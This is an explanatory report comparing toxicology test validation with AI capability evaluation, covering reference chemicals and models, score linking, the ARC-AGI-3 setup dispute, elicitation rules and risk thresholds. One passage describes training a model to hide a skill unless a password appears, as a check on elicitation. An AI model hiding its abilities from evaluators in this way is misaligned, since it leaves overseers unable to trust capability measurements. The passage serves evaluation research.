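Toxicologists choose different reference chemicals for different purposes. To check whether a new kind of test gives correct results, they need a wide range of chemicals, such as the 58 used to validate the skin irritation test.

Before using the test, a laboratory must show that it can classify ten chemicals correctly. The OECD chose chemicals that the test had already classified correctly and consistently in several laboratories, so a wrong result points to a fault in the laboratory rather than the test.

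A company that has developed a similar tissue has to test the 20 chemicals in the performance standards. An earlier edition of the skin irritation guideline, OECD (2013), gives the full list. The number after each chemical is its score in rabbits, and a chemical that scores 2.3 or more counts as an irritant. Bold type marks the chemicals that the original validated tests misclassified.

| Irritant in rabbits | Not an irritant in rabbits |
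|---|---|
| 1-decanol (2.3) | **1-bromo-4-chlorobutane (0)** |
| Cyclamen aldehyde (2.3) | Diethyl phthalate (0) |
| 1-bromohexane (2.7) | Naphthalene acetic acid (0) |
| 2-chloromethyl-3,5-dimethyl-4-methoxypyridine HCl (2.7) | Allyl phenoxy-acetate (0.3) |
| **Di-n-propyl disulphide (3)** | Isopropanol (0.3) |
| Potassium hydroxide, 5% in water (3) | **4-methyl-thio-benzaldehyde (1)** |
| Benzenethiol, 5-(1,1-dimethylethyl)-2-methyl (3.3) | Methyl stearate (1) |
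| 1-methyl-3-phenyl-1-piperazine (3.3) | Heptyl butyrate (1.7) |
| Heptanal (3.4) | Hexyl salicylate (2) |
| Tetrachloroethylene (4) | **Cinnamaldehyde (2)** |

The list of reference chemicals includes some that the original tests misclassify, because OECD wants it to reflect those tests' actual accuracy. The original tests correctly identify nine of the ten irritants and seven of the ten non-irritants. A similar test must reach at least 80% sensitivity, 70% specificity and 75% accuracy.

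OECD set the sensitivity requirement below the original 90% because two of the "irritants", 1-decanol and di-n-propyl disulphide, irritate rabbits but not people. For these two, a negative result in tissue grown from human cells may be correct. They are the only irritants on the list that more than one laboratory may miss.

Even an established right answer can change. The cutoff in rabbits rose from 2.0 to 2.3 when the United Nations labelling system was introduced in 2008, so the European validation centre had to revise its list and its accuracy targets.

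The standards have still saved a lot of work. Validators used them, or an earlier version, for the SkinEthic and LabCyte tissues, and OECD (2019) reports on two more, epiCS and Skin+. But the standards are meant for tests that closely resemble a validated one. OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023) says performance standards have worked well for tests that use the same technology to measure the same thing. Workshop participants had not yet settled what the standards should require when tests use different techniques to study the same biological process.

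### What makes a good reference chemical?

OECD's Guidance Document 34 and the skin irritation standards ask for much the same properties:

- The chemicals cover the range of responses that the test can measure.
- They have given consistent results in the validated test, and in the reference test or the species of concern.
- They have a well-defined structure and purity.
- Laboratories can easily buy them.
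- They are not excessively hazardous, or too expensive to dispose of.
- The developers of the new test did not use them to develop it.

Validators should also mostly avoid chemicals that anyone could classify without a biological test, such as a very strong acid that is certain to burn skin. A correct result on those is little evidence that the test works.

A short list of reference chemicals can't be equally good in every respect. In *Exploring Multi-Objective Trade-offs in Reference Compound Selection for Validation Studies of Toxicity*, Ohto, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) studied lists that a Japanese validation centre had used for several kinds of toxicity test. They scored each list on how varied its chemicals were in structure, in physical properties such as how readily they dissolve in fat, and in toxicity. They then used an algorithm to search for lists of the same length that couldn't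 score higher on one of these measures without scoring lower on another.

The experts' lists, random lists and the algorithm's lists differed systematically in how they balanced the three kinds of variety. When Ohto and colleagues evaluated the same type of computer model with different lists, they got different results. They don't recommend any particular list, and their method ignores cost and availability, which real validators have to consider. But the study suggests that a test's measured accuracy depends partly on choices that experts rarely write down. AI evaluators who choose reference models would face the same problem, and could at least record why they chose each one.

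### Five candidates in AI evaluation

The table compares five possible substitutes for reference chemicals. The judgements are inferences from OECD's criteria.

| Candidate | Do evaluators know the right answer? | What range does it cover? | Will it stay the same and available? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen downloadable models | Rarely | Up to the best downloadable model | Yes, if someone keeps the files | Low, since the models are already public |
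| Hosted models at a fixed version | Rarely | Closer to the strongest models | Only while the company offers them | Secret questions go to the company's servers |
| Models with a skill added or removed | Yes, for that skill | Limited by the model that developers start from | Yes, if the developer keeps the files | Adding a dangerous skill makes a dangerous model |
| People | Partly, from their training and experience | Up to the best experts | No, because each study recruits new people | Low for written questions |
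| Tasks of known difficulty | Only how hard the tasks are | As wide as the writers can make it | Until the tasks leak | Some tasks are dangerous to publish |

**Frozen downloadable models** have a better-defined composition than most chemicals, so they would work well for proficiency testing. Evaluators could publish the range in which a frozen model should score on a given evaluation, and a new team whose result fell outside it would know to check for a mistake. Singapore's institute might have found its answer-extraction problem this way before comparing scores with the other two institutes.

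The software that runs the model still has to match. The OECD warns that two of its ten proficiency chemicals can give different results depending on the supplier. Similarly, two hosting companies might serve the same downloadable model with different settings.

A frozen model is a poor reference if the test's writers used it to choose their questions. For example, if they threw out every question the model could answer, its low score would reflect how they built the test and reveal little about the model's ability.

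**Hosted models at a fixed version** could cover the upper end of the scale, where the best downloadable models are too weak. But outsiders have to trust that the company has changed nothing. The company may also withdraw the model when evaluators need it to check a new version of the test. Evaluators could reduce that risk by using hosted models from several companies and running each new version of the test before the companies withdraw the old models.

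**Models with a skill added or removed** are the only candidates whose right answer evaluators could know by design. A developer could teach an invented programming language to one of two identical models. That model should then score much higher on a good test of the language. The developer could also train a model to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators failed to find the skill in that model, they would know that their elicitation was too weak.

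An invented language is safe, but success with it would not prove that a virology quiz works. Reliable negatives are also hard to make. A model may still have some of a skill that its developer tried to remove, and the developer would need a good test to find out. Leaving the subject out of training from the start is safer but more expensive. Participants in OECD's workshop noted a similar problem in toxicology, where it is laborious to identify chemicals that definitely lack an effect.

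**Human baselines** make scores easier to interpret. "Better than a virologist" means more to a minister than "52%". But a baseline depends on which people the researchers recruit, how much time they have and whether they try. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) puts several levels of human skill on the same scales as AI models. It found that models had passed every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but that human experts still led on "fluid intelligence". The statistical fit was somewhat unstable. Four of ten runs settled on a solution that placed the human levels slightly differently, which moved the estimated dates when AI reaches them by a few months to years.

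**Tasks of known difficulty** are part of the test method, so they resemble marks on a ruler more than reference chemicals. Evaluators can estimate a task's difficulty from how long it takes people or how many AI models solve it. They then have to decide how to spread the tasks across difficulty levels. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty can distinguish models very precisely within a narrow range of ability. A test with widely varying difficulties covers more models but measures each less precisely.

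### Putting two versions of a test on one scale

Evaluators have to replace tests that leak or become too easy, and then need to know whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational exams, offers a way to separate the two. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model solves a task is

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

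Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The slope, a, is how sharply the task separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. When a is 1, the units are logits, and a model one logit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it.

If every task has the same slope, this becomes the Rasch model, in which the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about an AI model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* notes that when slopes differ, evaluators also have to consider which tasks the model solved.

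The zero on this scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. If evaluators analyse two versions of a test separately, each version gets its own zero, so the evaluators need something common to both versions to connect the two scales.

Evaluators could put some of the same tasks in both versions of an evaluation. If those tasks are 0.7 logits harder on one scale than on the other, the scales are 0.7 logits apart. Evaluators could also run the same models on both versions and compare the models' estimated abilities. Shared models are often better for AI, because every task in the new version can then be new and secret.

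Suppose that evaluators set zero on each version's scale at the average difficulty of its tasks, and that all the slopes are 1. They run five frozen models on both versions, and the models score 0.7 logits higher on the new one. The models haven't changed, so the new version must be 0.7 logits easier. To convert a result on the new version to the old scale, the evaluators subtract 0.7.

The best model on the old version had an ability of 0.8, which gives it a 69% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. A newly released model has an ability of 1.6 on the new version, or an 83% chance, but nearly all the apparent progress came from the easier test. On the old scale, the new model's ability is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9, which gives it a 71% chance.

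The evaluators should also look at the five frozen models individually. If the increases were 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, the average would be 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.0. The link would then be far too uncertain for the evaluators to detect the new model's gain of 0.1. An increase very different from the rest may have a specific cause. For example, a model that had memorised answers to the old version would improve less than the others, or even do worse.

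This method relies on what the statistical software company Stata calls invariance in its glossary. If the theory fits exactly, a task's difficulty comes out the same whichever models researchers use to estimate it, apart from sampling error. The theory fits less well if the new version requires a skill the frozen models lack. For example, if its tasks involve operating a web browser and the frozen models are too old to do that, the link will make the new version look too hard and overstate newer models' abilities.

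Evaluators also need tasks whose difficulty is close to the frozen models' ability. With a slope of 1, the information a task gives about ability is P(1 − P), which is greatest when the chance of success, P, is 50%. A hundred tasks at that level give a standard error of 0.2 logits. If a frozen model solves each of the hundred tasks 99% of the time, the standard error is about 1 logit, and the model is nearly useless for linking.

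### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same principle to combine whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predict the model's score from these with nearly the same formula. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but enough models had scores on several benchmarks to connect old, easy ones with new, hard ones.

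The current Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These two anchor models, both hosted, set only the scale's zero and unit. The benchmarks are linked through all the models tested on more than one. Because Epoch AI analyses all the results together, a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

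The index agrees reasonably well with METR's "time horizon", which is based on how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a human. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The agreement suggests that human working time is a useful guide to how difficult a task will be for AI, at least for the mostly technical tasks in these collections.

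Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe a model that is better at some things than others. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. They also acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks affects the result, since splitting one benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

It's also unclear what equal steps on the scale mean. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a critical essay, argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. This matters more for claims that progress is speeding up than for ranking models.

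For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would probably want narrower scales. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes one for cybersecurity, which needed 34 additional benchmarks because the general index had almost none on the subject. Such a scale could connect successive hacking tests, but a score would still not measure how much damage a model could help someone do.

Companies can build private versions of Epoch's index, but they need enough shared data to make the scores comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party web page about the organisation, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too little of the data connects the internal and public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Governments that want comparable results could ask every developer to run the same few frozen models on its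 private tests.

### The limits of reference models

Frozen downloadable models trail the strongest closed models, so they are least useful at the frontier, where evaluators most need them. The evaluators in the example measured the 0.7-logit difference on weaker models and had to assume that it also held for a stronger one. Ho and colleagues had a related problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models did well on them, so the analysis probably overestimated their difficulty. The gap between downloadable and closed models may also be larger than it appears from benchmark scores, because Epoch reports some evidence that developers of downloadable models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

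Reference models are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. A developer may release five sizes of a model trained on much the same data, and they will tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

**n / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation within a family. With 20 models in four families of five and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 20 / 3.4, or about six. Adding a new family would usually be more useful than adding another size from an old one.

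The most serious problem is that evaluators know the real-world effects of few AI models, because uplift trials are rare. Without that information, they can calculate a test's sensitivity only against the results of another test.

Even if evaluators had ten models that they knew to be dangerous, they could estimate a test's sensitivity only roughly. If the test flagged eight of the ten, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, would run from about 49% to 94%. The test might miss half of all dangerous models or hardly any. If it flagged 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

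A pass mark of eight out of ten would lead to many wrong decisions. A test with a true sensitivity of only 60% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail about 32% of the time. Rerunning the same ten models would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few models.

The same arithmetic applies to the skin irritation standards, which also rely on only ten irritants. Toxicologists can accept such a short list because a new tissue must share its essential components with tests that validators have already checked on more chemicals. They use the 20 chemicals only to check that the new tissue behaves like the old ones. AI evaluators have no dangerous-capability test with a similar record to compare a new test against.

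## Can an evaluation protocol be locked when each AI model needs different prompting?

Evaluators can lock a protocol for models that need different prompts by locking the procedure for choosing the prompts. Toxicologists do something similar. OECD expects a protocol to include a procedure for selecting doses, so two chemicals can get different doses under the same protocol. Trial organisers also tell laboratories enough about each coded chemical for them to choose a suitable solvent. The laboratories can't change the procedure once the main trial has begun.

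### Why toxicologists lock the protocol

The OECD's guidance separates improving a test from judging it. In the first phase, called prevalidation, laboratories can try several versions of the protocol and choose the best. They also work out what readings to expect from control chemicals and refine the rule for interpreting results. The sponsors then decide whether to start the main trial, develop the test further, send it straight to independent review or abandon it.

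If the main trial includes many chemicals, the organisers may have each laboratory test a few first, and drop any laboratory that can't keep to the procedure. They can exclude results that a laboratory got without following the procedure, but they have to record why.

Without the lock, a laboratory could keep adjusting the method until it gave the right answers for the chemicals in the trial. The accuracy figure would then overstate how well the method works on other chemicals. OECD warns that tests often do well in the laboratory that developed them, or on a narrow range of chemicals, and then do worse in a validation study. The organisers may still revise the rule for interpreting results if the data clearly show a need, but they must justify the change and describe its effects.

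Developers can also improve a method after regulators have accepted it. A small change may need only a limited check against the performance standards. A larger change can require the same validation as a new test, and major changes need a new independent peer review. OECD leaves the amount of new evidence required to case-by-case judgement.

### One model, two scores

AI evaluators have a harder choice. If they give every model the same prompts and software, they can compare the results, but the setup may suit some models better than others. They learn more about what each model can do by tailoring the setup to it, but one model may then score higher because someone prompted it better.

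One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

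The dispute behind these two numbers began in July, after the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The setup also dropped the oldest messages when the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

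OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report the two kinds of result separately and label each one.

The choice of setup can change which model is ahead. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives GPT-6.2 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. With the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That is almost nine points higher than GPT-6.2's score with the same setup. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small difference between the two scores on the *Results* page may be due to chance.

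Adapting the setup for one model can also make progress look faster than it was. The results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of about 92 points. But the first score came from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, so about 37 of the 92 points came from the change of setup.

The adapted setup is more useful for judging danger, because a malicious user would have the product's memory features switched on. The standard setup is better for measuring how models perform with the same minimal interface, which is what ARC Prize originally wanted to know.

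### What the AI institutes recommend

The government institutes that met in San Diego in 2025 have since agreed on an answer in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document, completed in July 2026. The document divides an evaluation into generating answers and scoring them. Evaluators should always keep the scoring comparable by using the same criteria and graders for every model. How far they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. If they want to know what a model can do, they learn little from a prompt that works badly for that model.

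Evaluators who are free to adjust the prompts or settings should record each change they make, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected, and report how much reasoning effort they allowed the model.

The network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use the first, of perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves. They use the second, typically 70–80% of the questions, to tune the prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final run and don't look at them until tuning is finished. According to the network, tuning on the same questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

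This is similar to toxicology's separation of prevalidation from the main trial, except that AI evaluators repeat it for every model. But the network doesn't say how much tuning is enough, or how to make sure each model gets the same amount. It also leaves agent evaluations largely to other guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

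The network took three principles for designing a protocol from a US document, NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as is practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows how the first two can conflict. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft of voluntary guidance, released in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. The network's July document still links to that draft, so evaluators should treat its recommendations as preliminary.

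### Locking the rule for elicitation

Neither document gives evaluators the equivalent of a locked protocol, but evaluators could create one by fixing the elicitation rule before they see the model. The table shows what such a rule might contain, using invented numbers.

| What evaluators lock | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for tuning | Two people for five days and $5,000 of computing for each model | A favoured model gets more attention |
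| People and tools | Staff who have tuned other models may change prompts, tools and memory settings, but may not retrain the model | Nobody can tell what kind of user the score applies to |
| Stopping rule | Stop after ten changes in a row that each fail to add two points, or when the budget runs out | The team stops once the score looks reassuring |
| Final run | Five repeats on unseen questions, reported whatever the result | Luck in choosing prompts counts as ability |

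Two models could end up with completely different prompts under this rule, and people could still compare their scores as measures of what the same amount of work got out of each model.

The final run matters because choosing the best of many prompts inflates the score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on one model, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5.6 points above the prompt's true level. If the team tries only two prompts on another model, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high. The first model gains almost four points on the second just because the team tried more prompts. This advantage disappears on new questions, while any real benefit from a better prompt remains.

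Real differences between setups can be even larger. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made setup with which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The benefit of OpenAI's two settings transferred to other games much better. The company tried them on the public games, and a setup with the same two features still raised the score considerably when ARC Prize later tested a newer model on private games. Remembering past moves is useful in any game, while a strategy made for one game may be useless in another.

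Scoring the final run only on held-back questions makes the score less precise. If evaluators held back a quarter of the 107 text-only virology questions, they would have about 27. For a model that scores around 52%, the standard error would be up to 9.6 points, compared with at most 4.8 for the full set. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. Evaluators with a short test could tune prompts on a different set of virology questions and keep the whole test for the final run.

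Giving every model the same budget may still favor some of them. Evaluators who have spent a year working with one company's models will probably get more out of that company's next model in five days than out of a model from a company they don't know. They could ask each developer for its recommended settings, as long as the developer never sees the final questions. ARC Prize's adapted setup relies on features that developers designed for their own models, but ARC Prize also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. Without a limit like this, a developer could use the final run for tuning.

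The rule should also set a minimum effort. A company that tests its own model for dangerous skills may be happy to stop early, and an upper limit on the budget doesn't prevent that. An outside team could check the rule by applying it to the same model. If one team gets 40% and the other 55%, and chance doesn't explain the gap, the rule leaves too much to the skill of the people who apply it.

### Computing budget as a dose

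Toxicologists often test a chemical at several doses, because a chemical that has no effect at one dose may kill at ten times that dose. Evaluators could similarly run a model at several computing budgets and plot its score against budget.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A solves 30% of tasks with $10 for each task and 35% with $1,000, while model B solves 20% and 60%. An evaluator who tested only at $10 would call A the more capable model, which is true for a user who can spend only $10 per task, but not for one who can spend $1,000. The curve of score against spending also shows whether B is still improving at $1,000. If it is, 60% is only a lower bound on what B can do, because a larger budget may raise its score.

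A curve also stays useful for longer than a single score. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, readers can look up the score at $1,000 on the old curve to see what $100 will now buy.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes close to giving such a curve. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort with both setups. The table shows the score and cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
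|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard setup, an evaluator who tested only at medium effort would have missed 24 points. The score rose 16 points from medium to high effort but only about three from extra high to maximum, so it seems to be levelling off. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that this is typical as thinking time increases.

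But the model scored at least 96.7% at every level with the other setup, so it can get well beyond 63%. Toxicologists face a similar problem, because a chemical that does little harm on the skin, even in large amounts, may be poisonous if swallowed. Evaluators therefore need to try more than one setup before they treat the top of a curve as the model's limit.

The run at maximum effort cost the least with either setup, presumably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. If evaluators plotted the scores against the money spent, the model would appear to get worse with more money. It's better to set a spending limit in advance, as a toxicology technician sets a dose, and record the score when the model reaches that limit.

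Spending limits are hard to follow when models are expensive. ARC Prize's policy is that no run may cost more than $10,000, but all 12 of these runs did. If ARC Prize had stopped at the limit, it would probably have had no complete score for the strongest model it had tested. With a curve, it could have reported the score at $10,000 and then continued testing.

The comparison with dose is imperfect because a gram of a chemical is a fixed amount, while a dollar buys more computing over time and models differ in how much they accomplish per token. The score also may not rise steadily with effort. In the standard setup, Astra did much worse at low effort than with none, though each figure comes from a single run.

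### Comparing the old and new versions

Even a locked protocol will need changes, perhaps because a new kind of model can't work with the old software. To find out how much a change matters, evaluators can run a bridging study, in which they test the same AI systems, including reference models, with the old and new versions of the protocol. They should run both versions at about the same time, in case a company alters one of its hosted models in between.

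Before the study, evaluators decide how large a difference they will accept. They might treat two versions as equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the average change stays within three points of zero and no model's score changes by more than six. Suppose the scores of six models change by −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points. The average change is one point, with a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.5, so the new version passes.

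Suppose the evaluators add a seventh model, which gains 15 points because the new version lets it keep its reasoning. The new version fails, and they can't fix the problem by subtracting the average change from every score. The two versions measure different things, so the evaluators should report results from both, at least for a while.

ARC Prize's runs with GPT-6 Astra are in effect a small bridging study of one model at six settings. The adapted setup raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. No single correction could convert scores from one setup to the other, so ARC Prize has good reason to report the two sets of scores separately.

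The network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation to show how much has changed. Evaluators could decide what new evidence each kind of version change requires, much as toxicologists require more evidence for larger changes. The last column of the table is a suggestion, not part of the network's advice.

| Kind of change | Example of new version number | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
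| Bug fix | 1.0.1 | Rerun the affected tasks on two or three reference models |
| Addition or adjustment | 1.1.0 | Bridging study with limits set in advance |
| Significant change of design | 2.0.0 | Bridging study and independent review |

Evaluators should be ready to move a change into a stricter row, because the amount of code they rewrote doesn't tell them how much it will affect results. Singapore's institute gained 6.3 points in mathematics by correcting its software, and a "minor" difference in procedure contributed to the failure of the $4 million breast cancer cell trial.

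If evaluators change only the grading, they don't need to run the models again. If they have kept full logs, as the network advises, they can grade the old answers with the new grader and see which verdicts change.

### Watching a test after validation

Toxicologists are better at approving tests than at checking on them afterwards. A new test has to pass a review before regulators accept it, but OECD's advice on later checks doesn't oblige anyone to do them. It says people should "ideally" review the results of an accepted test from time to time, perhaps after a new scientific finding or once enough new results have built up. It also suggests watching the readings from control chemicals for signs that the test system has drifted.

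In 2007, the toxicologist Thomas Hartung listed the lack of monitoring among the field's problems. He has since proposed "e-validation", a set of AI tools for designing and running validation studies. *Navigating the AI Frontier in Toxicology*, a 2026 abstract, lists simulated studies and surveillance after validation among the modules of e-validation. Surveillance suits the problem Hartung identified, but the abstract doesn't explain what it would measure or who would have to act on the results.

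AI evaluators need to monitor their tests more than toxicologists do, because AI tests lose validity faster. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, came 18 months after the benchmark's release, and developers kept using the scores to compare models in the meantime.

ARC Prize already monitors the gap between models' scores on its public and private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the private tasks have leaked. This is a rough signal, since the gap also narrows when models get close to 100% on both sets. ARC Prize also replaces the whole benchmark about once a year.

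Evaluators could write the conditions for a review into the protocol, so that a review doesn't depend on someone happening to notice a problem. One condition could be that a reference model's score moves outside its usual range. Another could be that developers add a feature, such as better memory, that the test setup doesn't use. The second condition would have led to a review of ARC-AGI-3 before July. Instead, the review came from OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to investigate a low score. A developer whose model scores low on a test of weapons-related skills has no such reason, so an outside evaluator would have to investigate.

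## What rule should turn an evaluation score into a risk decision?

The best available rule is probably a written one that defines in advance which results count as dangerous, safe or inconclusive, and that expires on a stated date. Toxicologists use rules much like this, though usually without the expiry date. OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of the capabilities they consider dangerous, but rely heavily on judgement to decide whether a model has them.

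### One test, one cutoff

The prediction model in the skin irritation test, a cutoff at 50% of cells alive, doesn't always determine a chemical's final class. Under OECD's *Test Guideline No. 439*, a chemical above the cutoff may not count as a non-irritant in countries that use an optional class for mild irritants, because the test can't identify them. The test also can't distinguish irritation from corrosion, which is permanent damage, so a chemical at or below 50% needs further evidence before it can be given a final class.

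Toxicologists have to settle the rule before the main trial. OECD wants the developers to base it on the earlier practice phase and write it into the protocol. In the KeraSkin results, for example, one irritant, di-n-propyl disulphide, had a reading of 63% in one run, while the lowest reading for isopropanol, a non-irritant, was 65%. Someone who chose the cutoff after seeing these readings could pick 64% and classify both chemicals correctly. The reported accuracy would go up, but only because of a two-point gap that might disappear with the next batch of tissue.

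Toxicologists have argued about such rules too, and at the 2002 Stockholm conference the rules were one of the two most controversial subjects, along with human data. Participants at a 2004 workshop in Berlin agreed on some terminology but not on how the rules should apply to different kinds of test.

### Two out of three

Some harms involve several biological steps, so toxicologists combine tests. A skin sensitiser is a chemical that can make someone allergic to later contact with it, as nickel does. OECD's *Guideline No. 497* contains several fixed rules for identifying sensitisers. The simplest uses three tests, and any two that agree decide the result. One test measures how much the chemical binds to protein fragments. The other two check whether it activates a gene in skin cells and whether it activates cells that stand in for part of the immune system.

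OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) compares the two-out-of-three rule with results in mice for 168 chemicals, of which 135 were sensitisers. The rule identified 74% of the sensitisers and classified 85% of the other chemicals as non-sensitisers. Individually, the three tests identified 70%, 71% and 81% of the sensitisers. If their errors were independent, the rule would identify about 83%, so the tests probably tend to miss the same chemicals. Some of these misses may be errors in the mouse test, which seems to give more false positives for chemicals that dissolve readily in fat. AI evaluators should also expect less evidence from three virology quizzes than from three independent tests, because a model that does well on one quiz for the wrong reason may do well on all of them.

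A result close to a cutoff could easily fall on the other side if the test were repeated. OECD therefore gives each test a borderline range, and a result inside the range doesn't count as a vote. For the protein test, the cutoff is 6.38% binding and the borderline range runs from 4.95% to 8.32%. OECD's *Impact of borderline results on the performances of the 2o3 Defined Approach* (2026) explains that analysts calculated the ranges from the variation between repeated runs in the original validation studies. The protein test's guideline already recommended considering a repeat between 3% and 10%. The analysts asked OECD, the European validation centre and the test's developer where those numbers came from, but couldn't find out.

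If no two tests give clear results in the same direction, the result for that chemical is inconclusive. This happened to 34 of the 168 chemicals. Among the other 134, the rule identified 82% of the sensitisers and still cleared 85% of the non-sensitisers. It did better than the original rule because it set aside hard cases. Of the 35 sensitisers that the original rule missed, 21 had a borderline result in at least one test. Setting hard cases aside is reasonable as long as users also report how many results were inconclusive. The OECD lets regulators weigh an inconclusive result together with other evidence, such as data on similar chemicals.

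OECD also considered a more cautious version, in which a borderline positive counts as a positive but a borderline negative doesn't count at all. It kept this version as an option for some uses, but its default treats borderline positives and negatives the same way. The cautious version would suit AI evaluations better if missing a dangerous system is worse than restricting a safe one.

### How AI developers reach a conclusion

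AI developers have used numerical thresholds, but not always to interpret results. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic used a fourfold increase in effective compute to decide when to test a model, not whether it passed.

Developers use some tests only to rule out danger. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it probably can't guide someone through a whole project. A high score shows only that the evaluators need a harder test. The European committee did the reverse with EpiDerm, accepting its positive results but not its negative ones.

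Rule-out tests become useless once every new model passes them. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the tests. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but that conclusion involved judgement calls.

Developers can also write a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It resembles Kane's argument from a score to its use. Writing the argument down makes weak assumptions easier to find, but small doubts add up. If a case depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%, and someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

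### Two companies' decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, gives two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI tightened security around the model while it continued testing. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and OpenAI released the model the same day with stronger protections against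 harmful use.

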